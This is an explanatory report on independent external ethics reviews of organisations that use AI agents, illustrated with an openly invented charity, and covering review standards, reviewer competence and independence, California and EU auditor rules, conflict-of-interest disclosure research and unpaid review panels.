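# Independent external ethics review of an AI-assisted organisation: who qualifies, who pays, and how much it can check

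## What an external ethics review is

In an external ethics review, people from outside an organisation periodically examine whether its conduct meets stated ethical standards. They report their findings, which compare what they saw with those standards, and their recommendations for change. Here, "reviewer" includes people who call themselves advisers, auditors, assessors or panel members.

An AI-assisted organisation is one, of any size, in which AI agents do work that staff would otherwise do. It need not build AI itself. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as email, databases and payments, without a person approving each step. McKinsey's *Governing AI with intention in the social impact sector* places the agents that nonprofits use on a spectrum. In its fundraising example, an agent at one end researches a donor and gives a person a report, while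 an agent at the other end completes tasks on its own, much as an employee would. The more an organisation's agents work on their own, the less its managers know at first hand about how it treats people. A manager can ask an employee why she turned down a grant applicant, but when an agent made the decision, the main evidence is the transcript, which is a step-by-step record of the task's instructions, messages, tool calls and results.

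The calculations and sample wording throughout this report use one invented charity with invented figures. Each quarter, its agents complete 12,000 tasks: they answer 9,000 enquiries, screen 2,400 applications for hardship grants and draft 600 messages to donors. Two outside reviewers each work three days a quarter, about 45 hours in total. That averages 13.5 seconds per task, which is too little time to read everything. Some tasks also matter more than others. Wrongly rejecting an application can leave a household without money for heating, which is much more serious than giving someone the wrong opening hours.

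The most similar practice in the academic literature is ethics-based auditing. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a structured process that assesses whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a person, an organisational unit or a technical system, and the auditor can be a department of the same organisation if it works outside the normal chain of command. An external ethics review is narrower because outsiders always do it and they examine the conduct of the organisation, including the staff who wrote the agents' instructions. Both practices go beyond legal compliance. For example, reviewers could object if the example charity rejected applicants without mentioning an appeal, even if doing so broke no law.

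AstraZeneca, the drug maker, went through something similar in 2021, when it commissioned an independent party to audit its AI governance. Mökander and Floridi observed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent the audit. Their paper, *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), reports that the main difficulties were familiar ones in corporate governance: getting decentralised business areas to share a standard, deciding what the audit should cover, managing internal communication and change, and measuring outcomes. A later account, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), reports that the company got valuable feedback from the external review. Three of its authors worked in AstraZeneca's R&D data office and had helped to build the governance under review, so this is the client's own opinion. The account is decent evidence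 that such a review is feasible in a firm of 76,000 people, but it gives little reason to think that the review improved how the firm treated anyone outside it.

### Five practices that people confuse with it

| Practice | Who asks for it | Yardstick | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| External ethics review | The organisation, usually by choice | A written ethical standard that the organisation accepts | Findings on conduct, with recommendations |
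| Financial-style audit | The law, owners, lenders or funders | Fixed criteria that the organisation did not write, such as accounting rules | An opinion on whether the accounts are fair |
| Technical evaluation of a model | Mostly the developer, often before release | Test tasks and thresholds | What the model did under the test conditions |
| Certification of a management system | The organisation, often because customers want a certificate | A published standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | A certificate of conformity, or a refusal |
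| Standing advisory board | The organisation's leadership | The members' own judgement | Advice, which the leadership may decline |
| Research ethics committee | The researcher, who needs its approval | Rules on consent, risk and the protection of participants | Approval, required changes or refusal |

Confusing these practices does harm because readers carry their confidence in one over to another. The word "audit" is the most misleading. A financial auditor tests a client's books against rules that the profession and its regulators have refined over decades, then gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no error large enough to mislead. Assurance here means the degree of confidence in a claim that a reviewer's opinion entitles a reader to have, and "reasonable" means high but short of certain. Ethics reviewers have no comparable rules. Mökander and colleagues wrote in 2021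 that widely accepted standards for ethics-based auditing of automated systems had yet to emerge. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, was still calling for minimum qualifications and transparent methods in AI assurance. Her firm sells such assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors, but the two sources agree on this point. A charity that labels its ethics review "independently audited" therefore claims a kind of confidence that the reviewers cannot provide.

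A technical evaluation examines something else altogether. Evaluators typically give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains; some tests probe what the system is capable of, others look for problematic behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make such results informative outside the settings of the test. The charity's case shows why an ethics reviewer cannot lean on them. Suppose the model behind its screening agent passes every test its developer ran, and a member of staff then writes a rejection template that leaves out the right of appeal. The agent follows the template faithfully, and the applicants lose out. Mökander and colleagues warn of this under the name "the fallacy of the broken part",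 the habit of hunting for a faulty component when most serious errors with automated systems trace back to flawed requirements. (NPR notes that some evaluations also assess a company's safety protocols, so the border with other kinds of review is not clean.)

Certification comes closer because it assesses an organisation. The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool*, a self-assessment for organisations that develop or use AI, defines an AI management system as the policies, objectives and processes that support decisions about AI. A certifier checks whether such a system exists and conforms to a published standard. This is useful, but an organisation can have a faultless complaints procedure and still treat complainants badly. Commercial products are also starting to combine the categories. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body,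 and AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical testing of its agents. An organisation that wants to know whether its agents are secure may be better off buying that than an ethics review.

An external ethics review differs from a standing advisory board in the evidence it examines. Board members discuss what the leadership brings to them and are not obliged to look at the organisation's records. Google launched its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 to guide its AI work and disbanded it about a week later. The Responsible AI Institute's *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance Through Independent Review* attributes the collapse to public criticism of the council's membership and lack of transparency. Google had publicised its commitment to responsible AI by launching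 the council, but the council had no time to examine anything.

Unlike external ethics reviewers, research ethics committees can stop a project before it affects anyone. Some organisations have copied this model for AI. RTI International's *New study provides insights into ethical implementation of AI* describes algorithm review boards, committees with expertise in data science, cybersecurity, law and ethics that oversee and approve an organisation's uses of AI. AstraZeneca set up an internal board to review its high-risk uses. An external ethics review happens afterwards. When the charity's reviewers open the quarter's transcripts, rejected applicants have already received their letters, sometimes weeks earlier. The charity can reopen those cases, but the review can prevent only the next quarter's mistakes, and only if the charity acts on it. An organisation about to use an agent for something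 dangerous needs prior approval, which a quarterly review cannot replace.

### Why a review needs a written standard

An external ethics reviewer can check a specific question, such as "Did every rejected applicant receive instructions for an appeal?" The reviewer can open the transcript of a rejection and see whether the agent's message included the instructions. A second reviewer with the same transcript should reach the same answer. Nobody can check "Is this organisation ethical?", because two reviewers may mean different things by "ethical", and even if they agree, no document in the organisation's files will settle the matter.

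Turning the first sort of question into the second takes more work than most organisations expect. AstraZeneca's board published five ethics principles for data and AI in November 2020, and the company then wrote a compliance document to make them more concrete. Mökander and Floridi record that the document's entry for "fair" includes the sentence "We treat people and communities fairly and equitably". This is no easier to check than the principle, because it uses "fairly" without defining it. The sentence on transparency is easier to check because it commits the company to clear assumptions, documented algorithms and explainable decisions, so a reviewer can at least ask to see the documentation.

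The UK tool comes closer to what is needed. It includes questions on whether an organisation keeps a record of the AI systems it develops and uses, what proportion of them the record covers, and whether the organisation documents all the concerns that people report. Its question about responding to concerns "in a timely manner" gives 72 hours as a rule of thumb, and using a number to clarify a vague phrase is worth copying. But most of the questions are about procedures, which limits the tool's usefulness here. An organisation could truthfully say it has a reporting mechanism even if nobody had read any of the past year's reports.

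A clause in the example charity's standard might read: "Whenever an agent rejects an applicant, the rejection message must give the reason and explain how to appeal to a member of staff." This specifies whom the clause protects, when it applies and where the evidence will be. A clause on donor messages could forbid claims about results that the charity's own records do not support. A clause on enquiries could require an agent to pass any question it cannot answer to a member of staff within two working days.

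The organisation usually writes or chooses the standard itself, which is the weak point of the arrangement. The charity could draft twenty clauses that it knows it meets, pass all of them every quarter and publish the score. Mökander and colleagues use the term "ethics shopping" for mixing principles from different sources to justify what one already does. They add that auditing is not morally good in itself, but they would let an organisation choose any set of principles that is coherent and justifiable. This is too generous for a review whose results go to the public, unless the reviewers may also say what the standard leaves out.

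Some of the omissions will be questions that no clause can cover, such as whether software should be screening applications from people in hardship at all. Reviewers may have a considered view, and the charity should want to hear it, but they can't answer the question from the transcripts. They should put that view in their recommendations, where a reader can recognise it as judgement, and limit their findings to what the evidence can settle.

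### Where things stand in late 2026

The most prominent promise of outside assessment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to check the same thing, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirement. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Desai objects that it does not define who may do the assessing, what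 independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest is an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to bias a reviewer's judgement, whether or not it does.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire the promised external auditor by 31 December 2026 and would aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Some laboratories have also moved towards evaluators who work inside the company. These arrangements differ considerably from an ethics review. The accord's auditor will check whether controls against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats and misbehaving models work as intended, and could do so without examining how the company treats its customers.

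Legislators have concentrated on developers and auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions safety audits in Illinois among the new state requirements. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that California now has two laws on AI auditors, one setting standards for verification organisations and the other creating a registry of evaluators. NPR, however, reported that no law yet mandated third-party evaluation. That could be consistent with the Illinois requirement, since an audit is not always done by an outsider.

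Organisations that merely use AI have only narrow legal duties. In New York City, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. This is a real outside check on ordinary users, but it covers one kind of decision and is limited to a statistical comparison of outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity. The example charity's agent screens grant applicants, so the rule would not apply to it even in New York. British and EU data protection law requires an impact assessment before high-risk uses of personal data. The charity might well need one, but it would carry out the assessment itself.

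The accord might apply more widely, because it refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models, and far more companies deploy models than train them. Crowell & Moring consider it an open question whether deployers will adopt it. For now, most organisations in the charity's position decide for themselves whom to invite, what to pay them, which records to show them and how much of the report to publish.

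## Who qualifies as an independent reviewer

An organisation that is free to invite anyone has to judge whether a candidate can do the work and whether anything in her position would make it hard for her to report what she finds. Most of the rules concern independence, but competence deserves attention first, because even a fully independent reviewer will find nothing if she cannot follow a transcript.

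### What a reviewer has to be able to do

Suppose a woman asks the example charity for £300 towards her heating. She uploads a bank statement, and the screening agent rejects her because her income is above the limit. The transcript shows that the agent counted a £400 payment into her account as income.

A reviewer who has worked in debt advice would wonder whether the £400 was a loan from a relative, since people who run out of money before the end of the month often borrow from family. A reviewer who can read agent records would open the tool call that fetched the statement, and might find that it returned only one of two pages, so the agent never received the page showing the repayments. AI tools can help search thousands of transcripts, but somebody still has to know to look for cut-off tool results. Finding out whether the charity has one unlucky applicant or hundreds takes skill in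 sampling and evidence, including refusing to generalise from ten cases that a manager picked.

A reviewer needs ethical reasoning when the facts are clear but the written standard does not cover them. For example, if the standard does not define income, the reviewer has to judge whether it was wrong to count a loan, considering what the income limit is for and who goes without if the fund accepts more people. The reviewer also needs to know about the people affected. If only a handful of rejected applicants appealed, a reviewer who has never met such applicants may take this as a sign that the rejections were fair, but one who has may know that people in hardship often don't appeal because they expect to lose and want to save their energy.

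Hardly anyone has all of these abilities. California's new law on AI auditors (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) sensibly requires the people on an audit to "collectively possess" the knowledge and skills it needs. The example charity could pair a former welfare adviser who has some training in ethics with an auditor who can read logs. If neither knows enough about security, they can hire a specialist for a day, much as DeepMind Health's unpaid panel commissioned outside security testers.

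Reviews of AI laboratories need a wider range of expertise. According to Jefferson Public Radio, guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues call for expertise in everything from privacy and cybersecurity to mental health. They also want auditors to examine the incentives inside a company. In Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023), founders of the newly launched International Association of Algorithmic Auditors similarly said that auditors must study how people use a system in practice. Semafor's example was an allegation that the insurer United Healthcare had pressed its staff to follow an algorithm's estimate of when to end patients' care, although the estimate was only meant to guide them. At the charity, a reviewer should ask whether the staff who hear appeals feel free to overrule the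 agent.

### What credentials show

The nearest thing to a licence for giving ethical advice is the certificate that the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities has awarded since 2018 to ethics consultants in American hospitals. These consultants help patients, families and doctors who disagree about care, for instance about whether to withdraw life support. A candidate needs a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of recent experience in healthcare ethics, and must pass a multiple-choice exam. The certificate is decent evidence that its holder knows the field's concepts and literature, but weak evidence of whether she would tell a senior surgeon that he was wrong. *Quality Attestation for Clinical Ethics Consultants* (Kodish, Fins and colleagues, 2013) describes a more searching method that the society had developed earlier: examiners would read a portfolio of the candidate's own cases and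 then interview her. This comes much closer to testing what a client wants to know, but it takes far more of the examiners' time.

ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, including that their auditors understand AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 is a reason to believe that a certifier can organise a competent check of an organisation's procedures. Its auditors will probably gather evidence well, but they may never have had to consider questions such as whether a hardship fund should treat a loan as income.

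The European Commission, which can make an ethics adviser a condition of research funding, takes a third approach and requires no certificate. Its 2012 guidance, *Roles and Functions of Ethics Advisors/Ethics Advisory Boards in EC-funded Projects*, calls for advisers from outside the project who have no conflict of interest and whose expertise fits the project's ethical issues. This approach suits the example charity best, since no existing certificate covers the mixture of skills it needs. The drawback is that the charity, which is the organisation under review, would have to judge whether an adviser's expertise fits.

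To test candidates, the charity could take a dozen old transcripts in which its staff have already found errors, remove the personal details, mix them with sound ones and ask each candidate for a short report. It would learn more from this in an afternoon than from most certificates, and it could show the results to anyone who questioned the appointment.

Registration in California's future registry of AI auditors will not be an endorsement, and AB 1405 requires the state to say so prominently on its website. To register, an auditor must provide a list of its certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its operating procedure. It must also show its registration number in its advertising, where the number will look like a mark of quality.

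### Whether ethicists have moral expertise

The name "ethics review" suggests that the reviewer knows better than other people what is right, but philosophers have long disputed whether anyone does. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that someone who is trained in argument, understands moral concepts and has time to gather and consider the facts is more likely to reach a sound moral conclusion than someone without these advantages. David Archard replied in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011) that philosophers build and test their theories on the moral judgements of ordinary people, and so cannot claim authority over them. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), Sarah McGrath raised the more practical problem that we have no independent reading of the moral facts against which to check a supposed moral expert, the way we can check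 a weather forecaster against the weather.

Experiments provide some evidence against Singer's side. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman presented moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and to other people. The order, which should make no difference to what is right, swayed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and specialists in ethics did no better. These were quick answers to short invented stories, whereas a reviewer has days and a colleague to argue with. But the effect remained in a 2015 study in which the same two researchers asked philosophers to reflect before answering.

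A post in ethics does not guarantee good character. Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed American professors for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat meat regularly, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten it at their previous evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers. A charity that wants an honest reviewer should ask about a candidate's past conduct and give no weight to a post in ethics.

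Even if the sceptics are right that reviewers have no special access to moral truth, their findings are no less valid, because checking whether a rejection letter mentioned an appeal, for example, doesn't require moral expertise. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, says that outside assessment can confirm a developer's claims, provide independence of method and add expertise. Only adding expertise requires the outsider to know more than the insiders.

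Recommendations are more open to challenge. If a reviewer cannot rely on her authority, she has to rely on her reasons, and the report should state them. Trustees can accept or rebut the reasoning in "The charity should stop counting one-off loans as income, because this penalises applicants whose relatives help them." If the report says only "In our expert opinion, the income rule is unethical", they have to decide whether to trust the reviewer. Even those who agree with Singer should prefer the first version, because his case for expertise rests on the quality of the expert's reasoning, so a reader needs to see it.

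### Independence and the five threats to it

Accountants have worked on reviewers' independence for far longer than anyone in AI. The *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, which many countries base their own rules on, distinguishes two kinds of independence. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion without being swayed by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means there are no facts so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the person's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered.

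A reviewer can have either without the other. The director's sister might be honest about the example charity's failures, and a stranger might soften every finding because she dislikes conflict. Nobody can inspect a state of mind, and a biased reviewer may sincerely believe she is being fair, so the rules deal mostly with circumstances that an outsider can see. The code sorts these circumstances into five threats.

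Self-interest is the most obvious threat to a reviewer's independence. Suppose one of the charity's reviewers owns shares in the small company that supplies the charity's screening agent. If she reports that the agent misreads bank statements, other customers may leave, which would lower the value of her shares. No money passes between her and the charity, so a disclosure form that covers only payments from the charity would not reveal this conflict.

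Self-review means judging one's own earlier work, and repeated reviews are enough to create this threat. For example, a reviewer might dislike the charity's rejection letter in spring and write a better one. In summer, she would then read the transcripts and have to decide whether applicants who received her letter understood how to appeal. She could avoid the problem by saying what the letter must achieve and letting the staff write it.

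The code uses "advocacy" to mean promoting a client's position so far that objectivity suffers. For example, the charity might invite a reviewer to tell funders how responsibly it uses AI, and she would then be embarrassed to report a serious fault. Familiarity weakens objectivity more slowly. By her twelfth visit, she may know that the operations manager is overworked and means well, and so accept a fourth assurance that the same problem is being fixed.

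The charity's director could intimidate a reviewer without an open threat, for example by mentioning in a friendly tone that the trustees are wondering whether to continue with outside reviews. Evaluators of AI models already feel similar pressure. California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears from evaluators who say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

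A threat to independence does not automatically disqualify a reviewer. Under the code, an accountant must remove the cause of the threat, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or refuse or end the engagement. The shareholder can sell her shares, and the reviewer who is too familiar with the organisation can hand over to someone new. A close family tie to the director is harder to resolve, because a second signature on the report would not persuade a rejected applicant that the director's sister was neutral.

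### What the rules require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 will apply to anyone who carries out a "covered AI audit" in the state, meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The companion law, SB 813, lets auditors apply for a higher status as "independent verification organisations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes its framework as voluntary.

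AB 1405 gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open its registry. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought that deadline forward to 1 December 2027 and set a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the verification organisations' criteria. (A law firm's summary on Mondaq mistakenly gives May 2027 for the registry in one passage.) The order does not mention the ban on unregistered audits, which still begins on 1 January 2029. If the agency meets its deadline, auditors will have 13 months to register before the ban begins.

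Europe's rules are older and cover fewer clients. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits every year at their own expense. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* contains the article's conditions for auditors, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds rules on how to perform the audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal for AI laboratories. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or would like to audit them, so they have an interest in the field's growth. However, most of the restrictions they propose would apply to people like themselves.

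| Question | AB 1405 | SB 813 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May a former employee of the client take part? | Not for 12 months, if the job involved material responsibility for, or participation in, what the audit covers | No specific bar; the organisation must manage conflicts | No specific bar; the auditor must have no conflict of interest | Only after a cooling-off period |
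| May a reviewer go to work for the client? | Not while taking part in the audit, nor may she negotiate for a job | No specific bar | No specific bar | Only after a cooling-off period |
| May the auditor do other work for the client? | Not if it would then have to evaluate its own work | Not if this makes it operationally dependent on the client | No related non-audit services for 12 months before or after | Must disclose financial relationships |
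| May the client pay? | Yes, reasonable compensation | Yes, at market rates, but never depending on the result | Yes, but never depending on the result | Yes, though other payment models need urgent study |
| How long may the relationship last? | No limit | No limit | Ten consecutive years | No fixed limit |
| What must the auditor know? | The skills that the subject requires, across the team | Sufficient technical expertise | Risk management and technical competence | AI evaluation, safety, security and governance |

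The example charity's review falls outside all of these rules, unless its reviewers also offer to check controls that California law requires. The charity can still copy the better clauses into its contract, but it has to read them closely because some are narrower than they first appear.

California's 12-month bar excludes only people whose jobs materially involved the subject of the audit, not everyone who recently worked for the client. This makes sense at a large company, where someone who ran the canteen has no stake in the fraud-detection system. In a small charity, almost everyone has helped with the grants at some point, so a 12-month bar on all former staff would be simpler and have little downside.

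The bigger gap concerns auditors who go on to work for the client. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a 2025 version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed amendments to restrict movement between auditors and their clients still further. The final law forbids such moves only during the audit, so an auditor can ask the client for a job days after signing the report. The hope of a job can bias a reviewer's judgement well before she mentions it to anyone. The 2025 version had to override California's general restrictions on contracts that stop people from taking work, which suggests that a private contract might not be able to impose the same ban there. The charity can avoid this problem by publicly promising not to hire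 its reviewers for a year after their review.

The legislature also softened the rule on investments. Its earlier version disqualified an auditor with any financial interest in the client other than the audit fee, even a single share. The final text disqualifies an auditor only if the interest "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence or objectivity. This is fairer to a reviewer whose pension fund owns a little Microsoft stock, but it also lets a reviewer with a large holding in an AI laboratory argue that she is still independent. The older rule was better in her case. Brundage and colleagues would at least require her to disclose the holding.

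The European rule is the strictest about other services. It bars auditors from doing related work of any kind for a year before and after the audit, while AB 1405 bars an auditor only from assessing something it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated. But the European rule lets the same auditor serve for ten years, which is too long for the charity because it would mean 40 quarterly visits to the same few people. Three or four years would be a better limit.

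None of these rules requires auditors to reason well about ethics or to know the people whom a system affects. The "professional ethics" that the Digital Services Act calls for concern the auditor's own conduct. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from its independence and competence standards if they follow their profession's own. Accountants' independence rules are at least as mature as California's, but an accountant who follows them may not know how a hardship applicant reads a rejection letter. The charity has to find that out for itself.

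Independence depends on who controls the text of the review as well as who the reviewer is. SB 813 requires verification organisations to reach their conclusions free of the client's control. According to Jefferson Public Radio, a letter signed by more than 200 researchers and evaluators in September 2026 goes further, urging AI companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, also makes independence a minimum condition in its AEF-1 standard, alongside access and transparency. The charity would need only one sentence in the contract, stating that staff may correct facts and the reviewers decide everything else.

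### Whether disclosure cures a conflict

Rules that don't forbid a conflict of interest usually require the reviewer to disclose it, on the theory that readers can then discount what she writes. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this theory in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to estimate the value of coins in several jars, which the students saw only briefly and from a distance. These estimators earned more for accurate answers, and each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

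Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than estimators who didn't know. The researchers suggest that an adviser may inflate her advice because she expects the listener to discount it, and that she may also feel a fair warning gives her permission to exaggerate.

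The advisers in the coin experiment were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. In a related experiment, *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Church and Kuang found that disclosure worked much better when the victims of bad advice could pay to punish their advisers. A named reviewer who publishes every quarter can also suffer for a bad report, so the coin experiment probably overstates how much she would exaggerate. But the estimators' failure applies almost unchanged to her readers. A donor who reads that a reviewer once worked with the founder must decide how much to discount her report, with even less to go on than the students, who at least knew which way the bias ran and could see the jar.

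Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had people choose between two lotteries, one clearly better than the other, after an adviser who would profit from the worse choice had recommended it. When the adviser disclosed this interest, people trusted the advice less, but more of them followed it. They apparently felt awkward about refusing, because a refusal would now imply that the adviser was corrupt or deny him a reward he had openly mentioned. The pressure eased when people could choose in private or change their minds later, and when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure.

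A small board of trustees could easily make the same mistake. If a candidate openly tells the meeting that he and the founder are old friends, the trustees may be reluctant to object. The charity should collect disclosures in writing, have someone other than the candidate present them, and let the trustees decide after the candidate has left the room.

Disclosure has worked better in other studies. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers the chance to avoid a conflict of interest. Advisers who knew they would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to avoid it, and their advice improved as a result. Sah's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019) found that disclosure could even reduce bias where advisers had a strong norm of putting the client first, as in medicine, but tended to increase it where that norm was weaker. Ethics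 review of AI agents is too new an occupation to have a settled norm of this kind, and its reviewers should put first the people the agents serve, who are seldom the client.

The charity should announce its disclosure rules before it looks for reviewers, while candidates can still decline the invitation or sell any shares that create a conflict. It should also publish any conflicts that remain, because readers are entitled to know about them, but it should not assume that publishing them resolves them.

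### Four hard cases

The example charity's founder proposes a former colleague as a reviewer. They worked together for six years at a different charity, and he now advises nonprofits on ethics. He has no financial interest, and California's 12-month bar would not exclude him because the example charity never employed him. The remaining tests are the general clause on relationships and the accountants' reasonable outsider, who in this case might be an applicant whom the charity turned down. If he and the founder have barely spoken in five years, she would probably trust his report even if she knew their full history, and disclosure is enough. If the founder gave him his first job and they go on holiday together, she would not, and the charity should choose someone else. In cases between these, the charity could appoint him on condition that the other reviewer handles anything the founder personally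 decided.

A professor of social policy offers to review the charity for free, while her department hopes to win a research partnership with it. She may believe that the partnership is the dean's concern, not hers. AB 1405 bars reviewers from negotiating for a job with the client, but its wording does not cover a partnership for their employer, though the general clause on business interests might. The European rule is a better guide because it applies to organisations and extends a year ahead. The department should confirm in writing that it will not enter a partnership with the charity during the review or for 12 months afterwards. If it refuses, the charity should find an academic elsewhere. Disclosing the possible partnership in a footnote to the report would not be enough, because her colleagues would still be hoping to win it.

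The consultant who wrote the charity's AI policy should not be a reviewer, because the policy governs almost everything the charity's agents do and she would be judging her own work throughout most of the review. AB 1405 would exclude her with no time limit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 keeps a management-system consultant off the client's audit for at least two years, and the Digital Services Act would do so for one year. AB 1405 has the better rule here, because the policy will still be her work after two years. However, she knows the agents better than any outsider, and keeping reviewers at a distance can make a review less effective. Semafor reports that when the nonprofit ARC tested Anthropic's models, its testers shared few details of their approach in order to stay impartial, and the company later concluded that disclosing more information beforehand would have helped them find worrying behaviour.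 The reviewers can still use the consultant's knowledge by interviewing her as a witness.

The last candidate has written newspaper columns arguing that charities should not let software decide who receives help. The only legal rule that could exclude her is a general duty of impartial judgement. An opinion is not an interest or a relationship, and the accountants' advocacy threat is about promoting the client, which she is unlikely to do. The charity may still worry that she has made up her mind. The written standard reduces that risk because she must base her findings on its clauses and can put her general view of screening software in the recommendations. If she finds that the charity has kept to its standard, sceptical readers have more reason to believe her than to believe a neutral stranger.

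She would be unsuitable if she had already said publicly that this charity mistreats its applicants, or if a campaign against such software paid her salary. The charity should apply the same test to enthusiasts. A consultant who earns his living helping nonprofits adopt AI agents has a financial interest in a favourable report, even if he has never written about the subject.

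## Reviewers who work unpaid

People tend to trust a reviewer more when she takes no money. A paid reviewer may lose her fee if she reports something damaging, and that risk can bias her even if nobody mentions it. For much the same reason, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, refuses payment from the companies it assesses, though its staff draw salaries. Outsiders, such as a donor to the example charity, also find this kind of independence easy to understand.

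The argument is right about the fee, but the conclusion that an unpaid reviewer is independent rests on two doubtful assumptions: that the charity controls nothing else the reviewer wants, and that someone who works for nothing can do the job properly.

### What an unpaid reviewer can still lose

A university researcher who studies AI agents might review the charity for free because she can't easily get transcripts of their work elsewhere. If the charity's director ends the reviews, her research ends too. Another reviewer might value the title, which could bring him invitations to speak and eventually paid work for other charities. Their directors will probably ask this charity's director for a reference. Such rewards can bias a reviewer as much as a fee can, and they are harder to spot because they don't appear in the charity's accounts.

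Loyalty to the mission is even harder to deal with, because it is usually a virtue. A reviewer who gives 12 days a year to a hardship fund probably wants it to succeed. Suppose she discovers that the screening agent has wrongly rejected forty households. She knows that if she publishes this, donors may leave and other households may then go without help. She could soften the finding purely out of sympathy for applicants. A paid accountant with no particular feelings about the charity might find it easier to publish.

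Some volunteers have none of these ties. A retired auditor who wants no further work and has never heard of the charity would be hard to influence, and leaving her unpaid removes one more way to influence her. The charity could ask each candidate what she would lose if it never contacted her again.

### Time, cost and rights

The example charity needs 12 days a year from each reviewer. If a volunteer is busy at her paid job in the spring, she may manage one day that quarter instead of three, and the charity can hardly complain because she is unpaid. Unless she states her hours in the report, readers will assume that she examined as much as usual.

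Unpaid work also narrows the choice of reviewers. A professor may be able to review in university time, and a retired accountancy partner can live on his pension. A welfare adviser who earns £120 a day and has to take unpaid leave would give up £1,440 a year. She would probably turn the charity down, although she is the candidate most likely to ask whether a £400 payment into an applicant's account was a loan.

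A paid consultant normally has a contract that states what the client must provide, while a volunteer may have only an informal email. If the charity later withholds transcripts or asks her not to publish, she may have no right that a court would enforce. In English law, a promise generally binds only if the other side gives something in return or if the promise is in a deed, a formal document signed before a witness. Her work might count as something in return, but she would have to argue this against the charity she had volunteered to help.

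### The DeepMind Health panel

DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, set up a health division in February 2016 and announced a panel of unpaid outsiders to scrutinise it. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) had nine members, including the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge and the former MP Julian Huppert, who chaired it. DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote that the company needed critical people "to yell at us". He chose all the members and had not worked with any of them.

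DeepMind Health's reviewers signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement, and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They set their own agenda and had their own secretariat. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report, and the company had no say over what they wrote. The company gave them £50,000 a year, which they could spend on outside experts without asking for approval.

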